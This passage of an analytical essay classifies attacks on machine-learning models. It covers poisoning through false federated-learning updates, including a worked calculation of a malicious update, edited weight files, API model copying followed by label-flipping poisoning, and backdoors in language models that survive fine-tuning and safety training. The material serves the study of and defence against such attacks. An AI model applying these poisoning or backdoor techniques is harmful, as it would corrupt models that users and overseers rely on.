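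Their games also don't allow direct edits to f, because the attacker can influence f only through X. To include such edits, the causative game would need another procedure, say A_M, that replaces f with A_M(f) after training.

Sorting attacks by stage doesn't solve the problem. Vassilev and colleagues describe model poisoning as an attempt to modify the trained model, yet they list it among training-stage attacks. The attacker in Wang and colleagues' experiment acts after training but before anyone uses the model.

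### False updates in federated learning

In federated learning, participants called clients train a shared model while keeping their data to themselves. In each round, a server sends the current model to the clients. Every client trains it on local data and returns an update containing the changes to the weights. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the shared model.

Suppose one weight is 2.0 and there are ten clients with equal amounts of data. If each client sends an update of +0.1, the weight becomes 2.1. Now suppose one client is an attacker who wants the weight to be 5.0, and who can guess what the other nine will send. The attacker needs an update u that satisfies

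2.0 + (9 × 0.1 + u) / 10 = 5.0

so u = 29.1. The attacker can send that number without training on anything.

If the server clipped every update to at most 1.0, the weight would reach only 2.19. Vassilev and colleagues say that such clipping can help to some extent. But attackers can make false updates look ordinary. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack called ALIE, which uses statistics of honest updates to stay within a plausible range while still shifting the average. *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) points out that the server has no access to the clients' raw data, so it can't check a suspicious update against the data behind it.

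A client can instead poison its local data and train honestly on it, but this restricts the attacker to updates that training can produce. In one test in *FedGraph* (2026), a backdoor planted through local data worked 13 per cent of the time with one compromised client, 15 per cent with two and 73 per cent with three. Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, studied a single malicious client that manipulated its updates directly. According to the survey *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020), they showed that direct manipulation is much more effective than poisoning the data.

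Whether a false update fits the 2006 definition depends on what counts as the learner. If the learner is the program on each client's machine, its training data consists of local examples, and the attacker can send a false update without changing any of them. If the learner is the whole federated procedure, H reads the updates, so they arguably count as training data. This argument doesn't extend to an edited weight file, because no learner reads anything after the edit.

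### Route or result

One can define a causative attack by its route, as influence over training data, or by its result, as a change to the model:

| Attack | Defined by route | Defined by result |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | Causative | Causative |
| False update from a client | Causative if updates count as training data | Causative |
| Altered training code | Not causative | Causative |
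| Edited weight file | Not causative | Causative |
| Trigger in a later query | Exploratory | Exploratory |

Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack of the third type that manipulates the random choices made in training a network, which lowers the finished model's accuracy on chosen classes. The attacker has what the 2006 paper elsewhere calls "some measure of control over the training of the learner", but that control doesn't come from the data.

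The argument for defining causative attacks by result is that users face the same danger however the attacker changed the model. Someone who could only send articles to Wang and colleagues' two altered models would have trouble telling which one had trained on poisoned examples. *Threats to Federated Learning* in effect adopts this definition when it treats data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, since poisoned data also changes the updates.

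However, a definition by result includes attacks that have little to do with learning. An intruder who overwrites the weight file with random numbers has changed the model, but could have damaged any program the same way. The 2006 definition was right to leave out edited weights if causative attacks are special because, as Barreno argued, only a system that learns can learn the wrong thing. But it is too narrow if the purpose is to separate attackers who must work with the model's existing faults from those who can create new ones.

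The route also matters for defence. A company that downloads a model can detect edits made after publication by comparing the file's cryptographic hash with the one the developer published. This check would not detect a backdoor from poisoned training data, because the developer's own copy contains it too. Screening training examples, as RONI does, could catch some poisoned data but would not detect an edit to the model file.

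How a backdoor is inserted may also affect how long it lasts. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning easily overwrites backdoors from poisoned data, while direct changes to the weights are better suited to surviving it. However, *Lazare, veni foras* cites Hubinger and colleagues' finding that backdoors inserted through fine-tuning persisted through safety training.

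### Probing, then poisoning

An attacker can also use an exploratory attack to prepare a causative one. In *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the exploratory attack on DatumBox, an online service that labelled texts as subjective or objective. A free account allowed 1,000 queries a day. The attacker knew nothing about the service's training data or method, but could send it tweets and train a copy on the labels it returned.

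After 10,000 queries, half used for training and half for testing, the copy disagreed with the service on about 13 per cent of tweets. A copy trained on only 100 tweets disagreed on more than 30 per cent. To save queries, Shi and colleagues ran new tweets through this weaker copy and sent the service only those it classified with low confidence. Another 1,007 queries chosen this way reduced the disagreement to about 19 per cent, while the same number of random queries left it at about 31 per cent. These figures are rough because the test set contained only 100 tweets.

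The attacker can then use the copy to plan either kind of attack. For evasion, the attacker picks texts close to the copy's decision boundary because the service is likely to misclassify them. Shi and colleagues reported no success rate for this evasion attack because they had no correct labels to check against.

For poisoning, Shi and colleagues assumed a service that retrains on users' corrections. The attacker picks the texts that the copy classifies with the most confidence, reverses their labels and submits them as corrections. When the researchers reversed 10 per cent of the labels in a set of 1,000 texts, the retrained classifier labelled 48 per cent of texts differently from the original, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. But they ran this test on their own classifier, trained on 1,107 tweets, rather than on DatumBox. That classifier seems to have been the copy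 itself, so the result doesn't show how much an imperfect copy would weaken the attack.

A one-shot causative game can't represent this sequence because the attacker uses A_T to shape the training data before f exists, and so can't base A_T on f's outputs. In the iterated game, the attacker can probe f in one round, as part of A_E, and use the outputs to choose A_T for the next.

### An action, a capability or a campaign

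Whether Shi and colleagues' attack is exploratory or causative depends on what the label describes. It could describe a single action, what the attacker is able to do, or the whole campaign. Suppose that a service retrains on users' corrections:

| What the attacker does | Label for each action | Label for the capability | Label for the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries the service and copies it | Exploratory | Causative | Exploratory |
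| Queries it, then sends a text that evades it | Exploratory, exploratory | Causative | Exploratory |
| Queries it, then submits false corrections | Exploratory, causative | Causative | Causative |
| Plants a backdoor through corrections, then sends the trigger | Causative, exploratory | Causative | Causative |

Labeling people by what they are able to do puts every user of the service in the causative class, even someone who only sends queries. It did the same to everyone who sent mail to a retrained spam filter. This kind of label is still useful before an attack, when a defender needs to know what could go wrong.

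The label for the campaign is closest to the formal causative game, whose attacker also has A_E. But a backdoor and Shi and colleagues' poisoning attack get the same label, although their steps come in the opposite order. The order matters to a defender. Vassilev and colleagues note that copying a model is often a step towards other attacks, so preventing it can stop the attacks that would have followed. A limit on queries might therefore hinder an attacker who needs a copy to choose the false corrections, but it would not affect poisoned documents already in the training data.

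Labelling each action as causative or exploratory preserves the order of the steps, and is enough to describe both backdoors and probing followed by poisoning. To include edited weights, "causative" must be defined more widely, as any action that changes the model. The route the attacker used then needs a separate label, such as training data, client updates, training code or weights. Under this scheme, the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment is a causative step through training data followed by an exploratory query. The backdoor Astra wrote differs only in the first step, which is causative through the weights.
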